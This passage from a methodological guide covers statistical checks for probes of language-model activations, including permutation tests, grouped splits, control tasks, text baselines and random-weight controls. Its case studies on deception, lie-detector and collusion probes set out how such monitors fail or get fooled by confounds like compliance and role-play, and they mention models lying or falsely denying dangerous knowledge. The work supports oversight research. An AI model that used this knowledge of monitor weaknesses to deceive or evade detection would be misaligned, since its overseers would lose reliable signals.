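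A team can avoid the correction by choosing the layer without the test set. It cross-validates within the 160 training responses, picks a layer, and uses the 40 test responses once. Then 26 correct answers would have a p-value of 0.04. The team can also choose the layer by a fixed convention. Mehrafarin and Konstas report the middle of three late layers in their main text and list all three in an appendix, where the layer they chose is within 0.003 AUROC of the best for both models. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting the trend across layers as well as the peak, and checking that findings hold across random seeds and data splits.

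A team that also tries five token positions at each layer has 160 probes. If these were independent, the best would reach 26 out of 40 by luck 99.9% of the time. The team therefore has to take the permuted maximum over every probe it tried, including any it left out of the paper.

### Shuffling pairs and groups

Shuffling the labels gives a valid null distribution only if, with no real effect, every shuffled labelling was as likely as the actual one. Paired and grouped data both violate this condition, and they bias the null in opposite directions.

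Suppose the 40 test responses are an honest and a deceptive answer to each of 20 prompts. A useless probe often gives both answers to a prompt the same label, because their activations share the prompt's content, and it then gets exactly one of the two right. Its accuracy therefore stays closer to 50% than it would if the probe guessed each label at random. Shuffling all 40 labels freely puts two deceptive labels on some pairs and none on others, which spreads the null scores too widely and makes the p-value too high. The program should instead flip a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its two labels. Twenty pairs allow about a million different labellings, which is more than enough for the test.

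Now suppose the 40 responses come from eight scenarios, five from each, and all five share a label. In the extreme case, the probe gets all five responses in a scenario right or all five wrong. Thirty correct responses out of 40 would have a p-value of 0.001 if the responses were independent, but here they amount to six correct scenarios out of eight, which has a p-value of 0.14. The program therefore has to shuffle labels between scenarios while giving all five responses in a scenario the same label. Four deceptive and four honest scenarios allow only 70 labellings, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.014.

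The program can also shuffle labels within groups to hold a third variable fixed. In the neuroscience study *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, the researchers shuffled labels separately within correct and incorrect trials, which broke only the link between the neurons and the variable of interest. If a language model lies more often about medicine than about sport, shuffling labels within each topic keeps that difference in the null distribution, so a probe that has only learned to recognise topics should not beat chance.

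A permutation test should shuffle independent units, and individual scores may not be independent. Mehrafarin and Konstas took 25 tasks and tested each task's probe on every other task, which gave 600 scores. For one model, the average AUROC was 0.71 between tasks of the same reasoning type and 0.65 between tasks of different types. Scores that share a task are not independent, so the researchers shuffled the type labels among the 25 tasks rather than the 600 scores. None of 100,000 shuffles gave a difference as large as the real one.

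### Leakage between training and test

Leakage means that the training data contain information about the test examples that the probe would not have in real use. Suppose all responses in a scenario share a label and the team splits the responses at random. Most test responses then come from scenarios that also appear in the training set, so a probe can predict their labels by recognising the scenario. The team can detect this leak by shuffling labels between whole scenarios, so that responses in the same scenario still share a label. The null probes can then use the scenario to predict the label too, which raises their scores. If the team instead shuffles labels between individual responses, the null scores stay near 50% even though the leak raises the real score.

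The better solution is to keep related examples on the same side of the split. What counts as related depends on the data and the claim:

- **Pairs.** Both answers to a prompt belong on the same side. Separating them can push the score below chance, because the test response's near-twin in the training set has the opposite label.
- **Templates.** Many datasets fill one sentence pattern with different names or facts. A random split then tests the probe on near-copies of its training examples.
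- **Scenarios.** If the claim is that a probe detects deception in new situations, the test situations have to be new.

Token-level probes need the same care. Mehrafarin and Konstas take one chain of reasoning per question, which gives an average of 185 labelled activations for one model and 238 for the other. They split the data by question, so no probe is tested on a chain it was trained on.

A program can check that no group appears on both sides of a split, and it can search for test texts that share long runs of words with training texts. The Python library scikit-learn has functions for grouped splits. The team has to supply a column that names the groups that matter, because the program cannot determine them itself.

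### A probe for collusion

In 2026 researchers trained linear probes to detect collusion among AI agents and scored them with both kinds of split. Earlier work on a 70-billion-parameter model had separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. The new experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 200 prompts, in matched pairs that differed only in whether they told an agent to act honestly or to collude. The researchers trained a separate probe on the last token's activation at each of nine layers.

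Under ordinary cross-validation, with prompts from the same scenario in both training and test sets, the AUROCs were between 0.61 and 0.66. When the researchers held out one whole scenario at a time, the average AUROCs fell to between 0.55 and 0.63, with seven of the nine layers below 0.60. Scores dropped at eight of the nine layers, by up to 0.06, and the best layer went from 0.656 to 0.625. The researchers concluded that ordinary cross-validation may overstate a probe's reliability, and that no layer reliably encoded a signal of collusion that carried over between scenarios.

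The evidence for the drop itself is weak. Each scenario contains only four prompts, so its AUROC can take five values, and the scores vary between scenarios with a standard deviation of about 0.33. With 50 scenarios, the standard error of the average is about 0.05, which is larger than the average drop of 0.03. The drop appears in eight of nine layers, but this is weaker evidence than eight independent results would be, because all the layers process the same prompts. The two figures also measure slightly different things, because the first compares prompts across all scenarios and the second compares them only within each scenario.

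Even setting the drop aside, these probes make a poor monitor because their probabilities were worse than a constant guess of 0.5. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, for which lower is better. Always predicting 0.5 gives 0.25, and the probes scored between 0.254 and 0.301. Their rankings, however, were slightly better than chance.

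When the researchers clustered the activations without using the labels, a few clusters contained more examples labeled as colluding than expected, with p-values around 0.007 to 0.014. They had looked at several layers and clusters, so they treated these values as descriptive only. They note that a positive label means the agent was instructed to collude, whether or not it did, and that the label could be predicted from the wording of the prompts alone. They don't claim that the model has no representation of collusion. For the next stage of the project, they planned to hold out whole matched groups.

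### Control tasks and selectivity

Grouped splits stop a probe from raising its test score through memorisation, and control tasks measure how much it can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* for probes that label each word with its part of speech.

They gave every distinct word a random tag and then used that tag wherever the word occurred, whatever the context. "Run" might become an adjective in every sentence. A language model has no reason to represent these arbitrary tags, so a probe can only learn them by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They define

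selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Using activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018, they found these accuracies in per cent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags. The large network learns the random tags almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. Even the linear probe memorises a good deal. Using a much smaller hidden layer improved selectivity. Dropout, a popular way to limit overfitting by switching off random units during training, did not reliably improve it.

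Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe relies on it there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to using the control task as one. Real words can be ambiguous ("love" can be a noun or a verb), but the control task gives each word a single tag. The ideal probe for it is therefore a lookup table that returns the tag seen in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. The paper also disputes that memorising is a fault, because knowing a language includes knowing individual words. It recommends that teams use the best probe they can train, even if its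 selectivity is low.

The paper's alternative compares inputs instead of labels. The researchers train one probe on the model's activations and another on vectors that identify each word but carry no context, and then measure how much less uncertainty about the word's tag remains with the activations. They call this difference the gain. For English, it was 0.16 bits out of an initial uncertainty of 3.61 bits. The estimate was slightly negative in six of eleven languages, which reflects estimation error because the gain can't be negative in theory. The researchers acknowledge that the method is limited because activations can't contain more information about a sentence than the sentence itself does. A probe can show that the information is easy to extract, but the researchers don't provide a way to measure how easy it is.

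Another objection is to the assumption that only the probe can solve the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that replaces the separate classifier with a trained prompt. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By this measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The researchers therefore question whether random tags keep the representation from helping. The tags depend only on the word, and the activations contain the word's identity, so a high control score can reflect the activations as well as the probe.

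*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) tries to avoid the choice between accuracy and selectivity. It counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, including those added by learning or describing the probe. A probe that memorises thousands of arbitrary tags therefore needs more bits. The paper reports that the measure works without the tuning that selectivity requires, even with a probe that had scored badly on selectivity.

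Researchers still use control tasks despite the objections. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the original method to part-of-speech tags, and Barez and colleagues list control-task baselines among the standards for probing studies. Mehrafarin and Konstas adapted control tasks to test for a different shortcut, predicting success from position alone. A probe could score well this way because, in their data, activations from early in the chain succeed more often than later ones. One control gives every position a fixed random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate.

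For one of the two models, the real probes averaged an AUROC of 0.84, and the two controls reached 0.62 and 0.55, which are more informative baselines than 0.5. The weakest probe, for the other model on a task about judging causes, had an AUROC of 0.52, slightly worse than its fixed-label control, so its score gives no reason to think it had found anything.

A control task for deception must assign random labels by something that training and test responses share, such as the prompt template. Each response occurs only once, so if every response gets its own random label, control accuracy on held-out responses is 50% and selectivity is just accuracy above chance. If a control probe with one random label per template scores 70% under a random split, the probe can recognise templates. That score should fall back to 50% when whole templates are held out.

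## Could surface features of the text explain the score?

A probe can beat chance because of a surface confound, a visible property of the text that correlates with the label. The invented experiment has this problem, since a classifier given only the number of tokens in each response gets 25 of the 40 test responses right, and the probe gets 26.

A probe can easily learn such shortcuts because the activation vector at the last token carries information about much of the preceding text, including its length, format, topic and tone, which helps the model predict what comes next. Training a probe searches for the direction that best separates the two classes. If deceptive replies tend to be longer, a direction for length may separate them as well as a direction for deception would, and the logistic loss has no term that favours the deception direction.

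A permutation test can't detect that a probe relies on response length, because shuffling the labels also breaks their link with length. More data doesn't help either. With 400 test responses, a classifier that uses only length and is 62.5% accurate gets 250 right, and guessing would do that well less than once in a million tries. Shuffling labels only among responses of similar length would reveal the problem, but researchers have to suspect length first.

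### Finding the candidates

The best place to look for confounds is in how the team got its labels. If it produced lies by instructing the model to lie, the instruction reveals the label. If a judge model assigned the labels, they will correlate with whatever influences the judge. If honest and deceptive replies come from two different datasets, they probably also differ in formatting and topic. The checklist in *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) includes role-play framing, high-stakes language, sentiment, formatting and length. Keywords and token position also belong on the list.

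A program can screen for simple surface features. It computes a number for each response, such as its length, its count of line breaks or whether it contains a given word, and takes the AUROC of that number against the label. A feature whose AUROC is far from 0.5 in either direction could explain the score. When the program tries thousands of words, some will have extreme AUROCs by chance, so it has to compare the most extreme value with the most extreme values found after shuffling the labels, as for the best of 32 layers.

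Word counts can't detect some confounds, such as the probability the model assigns to a reply or whether the reply follows the prompt's instructions. Detecting these requires specially built test data.

### Classifiers that see only the text

The main test is to train classifiers that have no access to the activations and see how close they come to the probe. Three kinds cover most of the range:

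- A length-only classifier uses the number of tokens.
- A bag-of-words classifier counts how often each word occurs and ignores the order.
- A text-embedding classifier uses a vector that a separate, usually smaller, model computes from the text.

All three baselines train on the same 160 responses as the probe and are scored on the same 40. They must also receive the same text, because an activation at the last token can contain information from the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) and the user's question. A baseline given only the reply misses any confound in the prompt.

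The program then reports the probe's gain over the best baseline, with an interval. Separate intervals for the two accuracies would be too wide, because both classifiers face the same responses and often fail on the same ones. Only the responses where exactly one of them is right affect the difference. If the probe alone is right on b of n responses and the baseline alone on c, then

gain = (b − c)/n, with standard error √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

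In the invented experiment, b − c has to be 1. Suppose only the probe is right on five responses and only the length classifier is right on four. The gain is 2.5 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from −12 to +17 points. At this rate of disagreement, the team would need about 170 test responses to reliably detect a gain of 10 points, or about 700 for a gain of 5. AUROC has no such short formula, so the program resamples the test responses many times, recomputes both scores on each resample, and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

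Picking the best baseline by its test score slightly favours the baselines. One way to avoid this is to require a gain over each baseline separately, as SIEVE does with a margin of 0.02.

### An effect that came down to one word

A one-word baseline would have explained the most striking result in Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's 2026 audit, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*. They gave GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) 300 unfinished sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". The model got 239 right. They then looked for SAE features that were more active in the 61 failures, averaging each feature's activation over the last three tokens, which in sentences like this include the object being handed over.

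Of 24,576 features, 146 passed a strict correction for multiple tests. The strongest differed between failures and successes by 2.93 standard deviations. An automatic labelling system had described it as a feature for cryptographic keys. This label suggested that the model might pick the wrong name because the sentence mentions keys and the model's concept of encryption interferes.

The feature barely activated except when the object was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that object and on 19 of the other 255. From these counts, a text-only rule that predicts failure whenever the prompt contains "the keys" has an AUROC of 0.838, compared with 0.839 for the feature. The feature therefore added essentially nothing to the phrase as a predictor of failure.

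In Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's own controls, a classifier on the raw activations reached 0.929, against 0.927 for the best 100 SAE features, so the dictionary gave readable names but no extra predictive power. Switching the feature off did not fix the failed prompts (two of the 45 came out right, compared with three before). When the researchers regenerated the prompts with five random seeds, sentences about keys failed 75% to 93% of the time, but this feature ranked first for only one seed. GPT-2 small therefore does have trouble with "the keys" in this task, but the explanation in terms of encryption failed.

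They also repeated the search without the 45 prompts. Only 5 features remained significant, and the largest difference fell to about 1.4 standard deviations. Part of that drop comes from lost statistical power, since only 19 failures were left to compare. Rerunning the analysis without the suspect examples is still one of the easiest tests to run, and a program can do it for every common word in the data.

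### A near-perfect probe beside a near-perfect text baseline

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, October 2026) reports a text baseline next to its probes, and their scores are uncomfortably close. The paper studies AI agents that ask a clarifying question when the request is already clear. The agent gets a one-line task, such as sending the draft addressed to Sam, and a workspace with three items. It must either act on one item or ask one question. A fixed rule stands in for the human supervisor and marks unnecessary questions. Two people who labelled samples blind largely agreed with the rule.

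Each scenario has two versions with identically worded instructions. In one version, only one item fits the instruction, and in the other, the request is ambiguous. A program compares the two prompts and stops if they differ anywhere except in the item descriptions. The researchers needed models that sometimes asked for clarification and sometimes acted on clear requests, and only 5 of 13 model families did both.

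Two linear probes were trained per layer at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its response. The behaviour probe predicts whether the model will ask a clarifying question, using only the clear requests. The belief probe predicts whether the request is ambiguous. Paired requests are always kept together in either the training set or the test set.

The study describes three controls on these probes:

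- **Shuffled labels.** Probes trained on permuted labels have to score at chance, averaged over five permutations. Five shuffles can expose a programming error, but they can't give a p-value below 1/6.
- **A position with nothing to find.** A language model computes each activation from the tokens up to that point. At the end of the instruction the twins have not yet diverged, so their activations must be identical to the last bit. If the belief probe beats chance there, the code has a bug. This control doesn't apply to the behaviour probe, whose classes are not the twins.
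- **A text baseline.** This classifier gets a bag of words plus the position of the right item, the items' attributes and the number of distracting items.

The second control is unusually well suited to automation because the correct answer is known exactly and needs no threshold. The software also runs the reverse test, which checks that different prompts produce different activations at the last position. This test caught a faulty version of one model in which an attention weight had never been filled in. The activations were the same whatever the prompt contained, so any probe trained on them would have been meaningless.

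The behaviour probes reached AUROCs of 0.997 to 1.0 in all five families. On Qwen, the only family for which Zavattari and colleagues report the figure, the text baseline reached 0.93 to 0.99. They conclude that their finding can't rest on the probes' scores. The agents always chose their most probable next token, so the text of the prompt determined the reply, including whether the model would ask. A classifier with the right description of the prompt can therefore predict whether the model will ask without access to the model's internals. The behaviour probe also scored well above chance at layer 0, before most of the network's computation.

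The gain over the baseline is uninformative when the baseline is close to a perfect score. A perfect probe can beat a baseline of 0.99 by only 0.01, so it would fail SIEVE's margin of 0.02 whatever it had learned. A program should check that the baseline leaves enough room for the margin before it compares the two scores, and report that harder data is needed if it doesn't.

### When a text baseline matches the probe

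A text baseline that matches the probe's score is not evidence either way about whether the model has the concept. If deceptive replies in a dataset are also longer, a length classifier will do well whether or not the model represents deception. In the agent study, the text baseline on Qwen was strong, yet moving the activations along the behaviour probe's direction turned 97% of 74 unnecessary questions into actions. That result needs its own controls, but a comparison of scores can't provide or refute this kind of evidence.

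If a baseline using only text length gets 25 out of 40, the probe's 26 out of 40 doesn't show that the model represents deception, because we would expect a similar score whether or not it does. The model may still represent deception, and the team can look for better evidence.

How worrying it is for a probe to tie with a baseline depends on the baseline. A tie with length or a handful of keywords is bad news, because those features can predict the label without any understanding of lying. A tie with a text-embedding classifier is harder to interpret, because the embedding comes from a language model that may represent deception itself. Comparing the probe with a large model that reads and judges the whole transcript is hardly a test of surface features. It tests whether activations reveal anything that reading the text would miss. That may matter most to someone building a monitor, but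 the simple baselines are more informative for someone claiming that a model represents a concept.

### Matched and reversed data

Better evidence usually requires better data, such as a matched dataset, in which the two classes don't differ in the suspected confound. The invented team could pair each deceptive reply with an honest one of nearly the same length, discard replies without a match, and retrain. If the matching worked, the length-only classifier's accuracy should fall to about 50%. If the probe's accuracy falls too, length probably explained its original score.

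Selecting pairs from existing data discards much of it, which would leave a team with 200 responses too little to work with. Writing the pairs deliberately is better where possible, as with the twin prompts in the agent study. A program can then also verify that the pairs differ only in the intended way.

A further test, which needs no retraining, is to reverse the confound. Suppose the deceptive replies were longer in the original data, and the team collects 40 new responses in which the honest replies are longer by the same amount. The length classifier, trained on the old data, should now get about 15 right. A probe that ignores length should still get about 26, while one that depends entirely on length should fall to about 14. Reversed data is more informative than matched data, which can only bring a confounded probe down to chance, where it looks like any weak probe. A score below chance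 is much harder to explain away.

Both designs control only for confounds that someone thought of, and removing one confound can create another. Work on deception probes has examples of both problems.

### Honest text that looks deceptive

Gupta and colleagues tested two deception probes published by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on Llama 3.3 70B. One probe was trained on statements of fact that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and the other on role-play stories in which a character has a reason to lie. The new test texts resemble deceptive text but involve no intent to deceive, so any text a probe flags is a false positive.

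In some tests the model was sarcastic or played a game of giving only wrong answers. In others it spoke as a character with limited knowledge, such as a medieval peasant or a visiting alien. A third group reused lies from the role-play data in harmless settings, for example by having the model play an actor rehearsing the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week", or paraphrase or translate someone else's lie.

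Both probes raised false alarms on 87% to 100% of the texts in the sarcasm, wrong-answers game, recital and counterfactual tests. The rates were below 36% on the alien, paraphrase and translation tests. On the medieval peasant test, the probe trained on role-play had a false alarm rate of 96%, while the one trained on instructions had a rate of 4%.

No single confound explains these results. If the probes detected only false statements, paraphrased lies should have set them off about as often as recited ones. The alien texts are also an imperfect test, since in the published example the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the probes respond to some mixture of role-play framing, false content and deception as a topic. Because the tests contain no deceptive texts, they can't show whether a stricter threshold would have separated lies from recitals.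 But at the threshold used, alarms from these probes can't be taken as signs of an intention to deceive. The researchers limit that conclusion to the probes and the model they tested.

### Eight lie detectors under role-play

The largest of these tests, from *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), used both matched and reversed data, with 8,916 responses from three models. For each question, a model answered once as a helpful assistant and once as a persona with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The researchers kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly, and counted a reply as a lie if it contradicted that answer.

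The eight earlier probes tested differ mainly in their training data. Most scored between 0.86 and 0.94 when each reply followed the system prompt that had produced it. But a classifier given only the system prompt would have scored 1.0, because every false answer came after a persona prompt and every true one after "You are a helpful assistant."

To remove that confound, the researchers placed both answers after the same persona prompt. They also built three reversed datasets:

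- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model finds the false answer more probable than the true one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, for example that 7 × 6 = 13, so the true answer contradicts the character.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule and the false one, "[11]", follows it.

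The AUROCs below are for Llama 3.3 70B and cover five of the earlier probes and the researchers' new one. An AUROC near 0 means the probe almost always ranked the false answer as more truthful.

| What the probe was trained on | Own prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood reversed | Persona belief reversed | Compliance reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
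| Stories in which a character may have reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts stated in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The same kind of facts, plus orders to answer wrongly (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

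The first probe was trained on examples in which only the instruction differed between the classes, and its score fell below chance when both answers shared a prompt. The fourth was trained on pairs with identical prompts, and its score barely changed, so matching the prompts worked. But in those pairs the honest reply repeats information from the system prompt and the dishonest one contradicts it, which may be why this probe did worst of all on compliance.

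All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance when compliance was reversed. The exception scored 0.956, but its direction seems to be flipped in general, since it scored 0.196 on the ordinary persona data. The other probes' below-chance scores are good evidence that they depend partly on whether a reply does what the prompt asked.

The new probe's perfect scores on the reversed sets are less impressive than they look. Its training data include questions with an instruction to answer wrongly, which separate truth from compliance and likelihood by design, and von Klinski and colleagues say the result is unsurprising. Its 0.976 on the shared persona prompts is better evidence, but it isn't independent of the training design either. A true answer after a flat-earther's prompt is both unlikely and non-compliant, so matching the prompts introduced two reversed confounds.

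The list of confounds is also incomplete. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" was almost perfect on all three reversed sets but still scored 0.171 with shared persona prompts. Some other confound, which nobody has identified, caused the low score.

The labels can also be disputed. A flat-earther persona that says the Earth is flat is sincere in character, so a probe that follows the persona's beliefs might detect insincerity reasonably well but falsehood poorly. von Klinski and colleagues chose their definition for safety reasons, because users receive the same false content whether or not the persona is sincere. A check for confounds depends on the definition, because a property is a confound only relative to the concept the team claims to measure.

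### Intent, or the wording of an instruction?

Probes trained on one kind of deception often do badly on another, and two studies give evidence against the simplest explanation, that the probes learned surface cues. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on factual statements, each shown once after an honest system prompt and once after a deceptive one. With the standard pair of prompts, a probe on Gemma 2 9B scored from 0.374 to 0.984 on ten deception datasets. Probes trained on a dataset's own examples scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained the information needed to separate honest from deceptive examples in almost every dataset, but the standard probe's direction often didn't capture it.

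The researchers trained 2,000 probes with different settings to see which settings affected the scores. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in scores, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. They concluded that the probes detect an intention to deceive, regardless of the content.

The results don't support a conclusion that strong. Every fact appears in both classes, so the probes can't use the facts to tell the classes apart, and swapping the facts should matter little whatever the probes have learned. Only the prompt pair differs between the classes, so changing it would have a large effect whether the probes detected intent or the wording or tone of an instruction.

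Natarajan and colleagues have evidence that the probes respond to more than a generic instruction. They wrote prompt pairs for 16 types of deception and tested the resulting probes on differently worded synthetic examples of each type. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 types, compared with about three types expected by chance. But the synthetic examples also came from instructing the model to deceive or not to deceive, so the instruction remains a possible cue.

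The researchers' own examples again point towards compliance as an explanation. In one, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, and it truthfully admits a problem with the 737 MAX. The standard probe flagged the admission as deceptive. They suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

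Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found a more extreme failure. They trained several kinds of probe on ordinary lies and tested them on replies in which a model falsely denies knowing how to do something dangerous. On a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, the AUROCs were between 0.12 and 0.19. A probe trained on examples from the same dataset as the test replies reached about 0.95, so the activations did separate lies from honest replies.

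The researchers infer that the model represents the two kinds of lie in opposite ways, but a confound would produce the same pattern. A false denial of dangerous knowledge resembles a polite refusal, while the honest reply admits to knowing something harmful. If refusals and cautious wording were more common in the honest training examples, the probe would rank the denials as honest. Training a bag-of-words classifier on the same lies and testing it on the same denials would help distinguish the two explanations. If it also scored far below 0.5, surface features could explain the result without assuming anything special about how the model represents lies.

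### Removing a confound can remove the signal

Controlling for a property is harmless only if the property is unrelated to the concept. For example, deceptive replies may be longer because a lie needs supporting detail. Matching the dataset on length would then keep only unusually short lies and unusually long honest answers. A probe that fails on the matched dataset may still work on typical lies. The team should report scores with and without matching and describe which replies the matching discarded.

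Some teams remove the confound from the activations instead of the data. They find a direction c, of length 1, that predicts the confound, and subtract each activation's component along it:

x′ = x − (x · c)c

If the difference between the deceptive and honest means has cosine similarity ρ with c, projecting out c leaves √(1 − ρ²) of the difference's norm, or 60% when ρ = 0.8. This calculation doesn't show whether the removed part represented text length, deception or both.

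Subtraction can also remove too little. Moustafa and colleagues applied a repeated version of this method to deception, training a classifier, removing its direction and training again. On one dataset this gave an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.84 for an ordinary linear probe, which suggests that the signal was spread over many directions. Information about length may be spread out too. After any removal, the program should train a new classifier to predict the confound from the cleaned activations, and fail the procedure if the classifier still can.

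For these reasons, a check should use confound removal to diagnose a problem, not to fix it. A probe that still scores well after removal has passed a hard test. If the score drops, the probe may have depended on the confound, or removal may have destroyed real signal. Finding out which requires new data in which the confound and the property being probed vary independently.

In the invented experiment, the interval for the probe's gain over length runs from −12 to +17 points, so the probe may detect nothing but length or may be fairly useful. The program should fail the claim and give the reason as "no gain over length shown, too few responses to rule one out". Forty responses are too few to support a verdict of "surface confounded".

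## Does the result depend on what the model learned?

A probe can beat chance and simple text baselines even if the language model's training contributed nothing to the probe's score. To check whether training contributed, the team repeats the whole analysis on a model with the same architecture but random weights. If a probe detects "deception" about as well in the random-weight model, the original score is not evidence that the trained model learned anything about deception.

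Randomising the weights removes only what the model learned. It keeps the link between the labels and the text, which shuffling the labels breaks, so it may reveal a confound that shuffling can't. Control tasks and random steering vectors differ from weight randomisation because they keep the trained model.

### Saliency maps and edge detectors

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the test for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced nearly the same map after randomisation of the classifier's weights. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no trained model. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed because their maps changed with the weights.

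Other methods gave mixed results. Maps from integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers randomised many layers. These maps were similar to the originals when the researchers compared only the size of each value, but the correlation fell to about zero when they included the signs. Whether a method passes can therefore depend on the metric.

### What to randomise

Each way of randomising a language model leaves something intact:

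| Variant | What it leaves intact |
|---|---|
| Draw every weight again | The architecture, and a fixed (now random) vector for each token |
| Draw again with each matrix's trained mean and variance | The same, plus the typical size of the weights |
| Shuffle the trained weights within each matrix | The same, plus the exact set of values, including any extreme ones |
| Randomise the layers but keep the embeddings | What the model learned about individual tokens |
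| Randomise layer by layer from the top down | Everything below the last randomised layer |
| Randomise one layer at a time | Every other layer |

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of saliency methods, includes the shuffled variant. A variant that keeps the embeddings (the vectors a model assigns to tokens before the first layer) is harder to beat, because embeddings already contain a lot of information about words. It suits claims about what the layers add.

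The top-down order works for methods that observe the model's output, but it is uninformative for a probe until it reaches the probe's layer. An activation at layer 16 depends only on the embeddings and the first 16 layers, so randomising layers 17 to 32 can't change the probe's score. If the score changes, the code has a bug. Probe studies should randomise from the probe's layer downwards, or from the first layer upwards.

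*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists random rotations of the activations as a possible comparison. Rotating every activation doesn't affect a linear probe with the usual penalty, since its weights can rotate to match. Rotation is useful for testing claims about individual neurons, because it mixes the neurons together.

As with shuffled labels, each random run has to repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layer. If the team trained anything besides the probe, it has to train the same parts of the random model. Otherwise the trained model could score higher only because more of its parts had adapted to the task. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) trains the token embeddings along with its classifier, so its baseline trains both of these with random layers.

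### How well probes do on random models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports uncorrected correlations, but it also compares trained models with 100 randomised copies. To test sentiment probes, the researchers averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences and trained a linear probe at every layer. The trained model's probes beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised copies. At a 5% threshold, this means at least five of the 100 copies matched or beat the trained model at each layer.

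A probe on a random BERT can still predict sentiment because the model gives every token its own vector, and the average of those vectors roughly encodes how often each word appears. The probe works much like a bag-of-words classifier, and words such as "awful" are strong predictors of sentiment. The trained model's advantage grew in later layers, but not enough to reach statistical significance.

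For part-of-speech tags, only the middle layers of BERT scored significantly above the random models. The researchers warn that this doesn't mean the other layers lack grammatical information. Much of that information is available from the token embeddings and remains after passing through random layers, so the researchers focus on how much the trained model improves on the random ones.

Their third test used a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and kept its trained embeddings. The probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, and it explained about 45% of the variance from the embeddings alone and about 38% after the embeddings had passed through random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end their lead was about 25 standard deviations. That number is large because the random models barely differed from each other, so it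 is strong evidence of a small gain.

Some experiments score much lower on a random model than on a trained one. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for readable features in individual dimensions of the activations, without training a probe. Its average score was 0.801 on the trained Qwen model and 0.608 on a random one, with similar drops for Gemma (0.763 to 0.603) and Mistral (0.844 to 0.679). None of 175 features reached the paper's threshold of 0.75 in the random Qwen and Gemma models, and 11 did in the random Mistral model. The paper used one random seed, and a single random model can't give a p-value below 0.5, so the evidence is the size of the drop and its repetition in three models. A program should use at least 20 random copies, which allow a p-value as low as 0.048.

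### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The most thorough study of random models concerns SAEs. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a paper presented at ICLR 2026, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three kinds of random model:

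- the original model before its first training step, which the Pythia developers had published;
- a model with every weight redrawn to match the mean and variance of its trained matrix;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept.

They also ran a noise control in which they kept the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with new random numbers every time the token occurred, so even repeated words had unrelated embeddings.

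The researchers sampled 100 features from each SAE to score automatically. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model described each feature from examples of text that activated it. The model then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in new examples were the ones that activated the feature. These judgments give the fuzzing score, whose AUROC is high when the description predicts where the feature is active.

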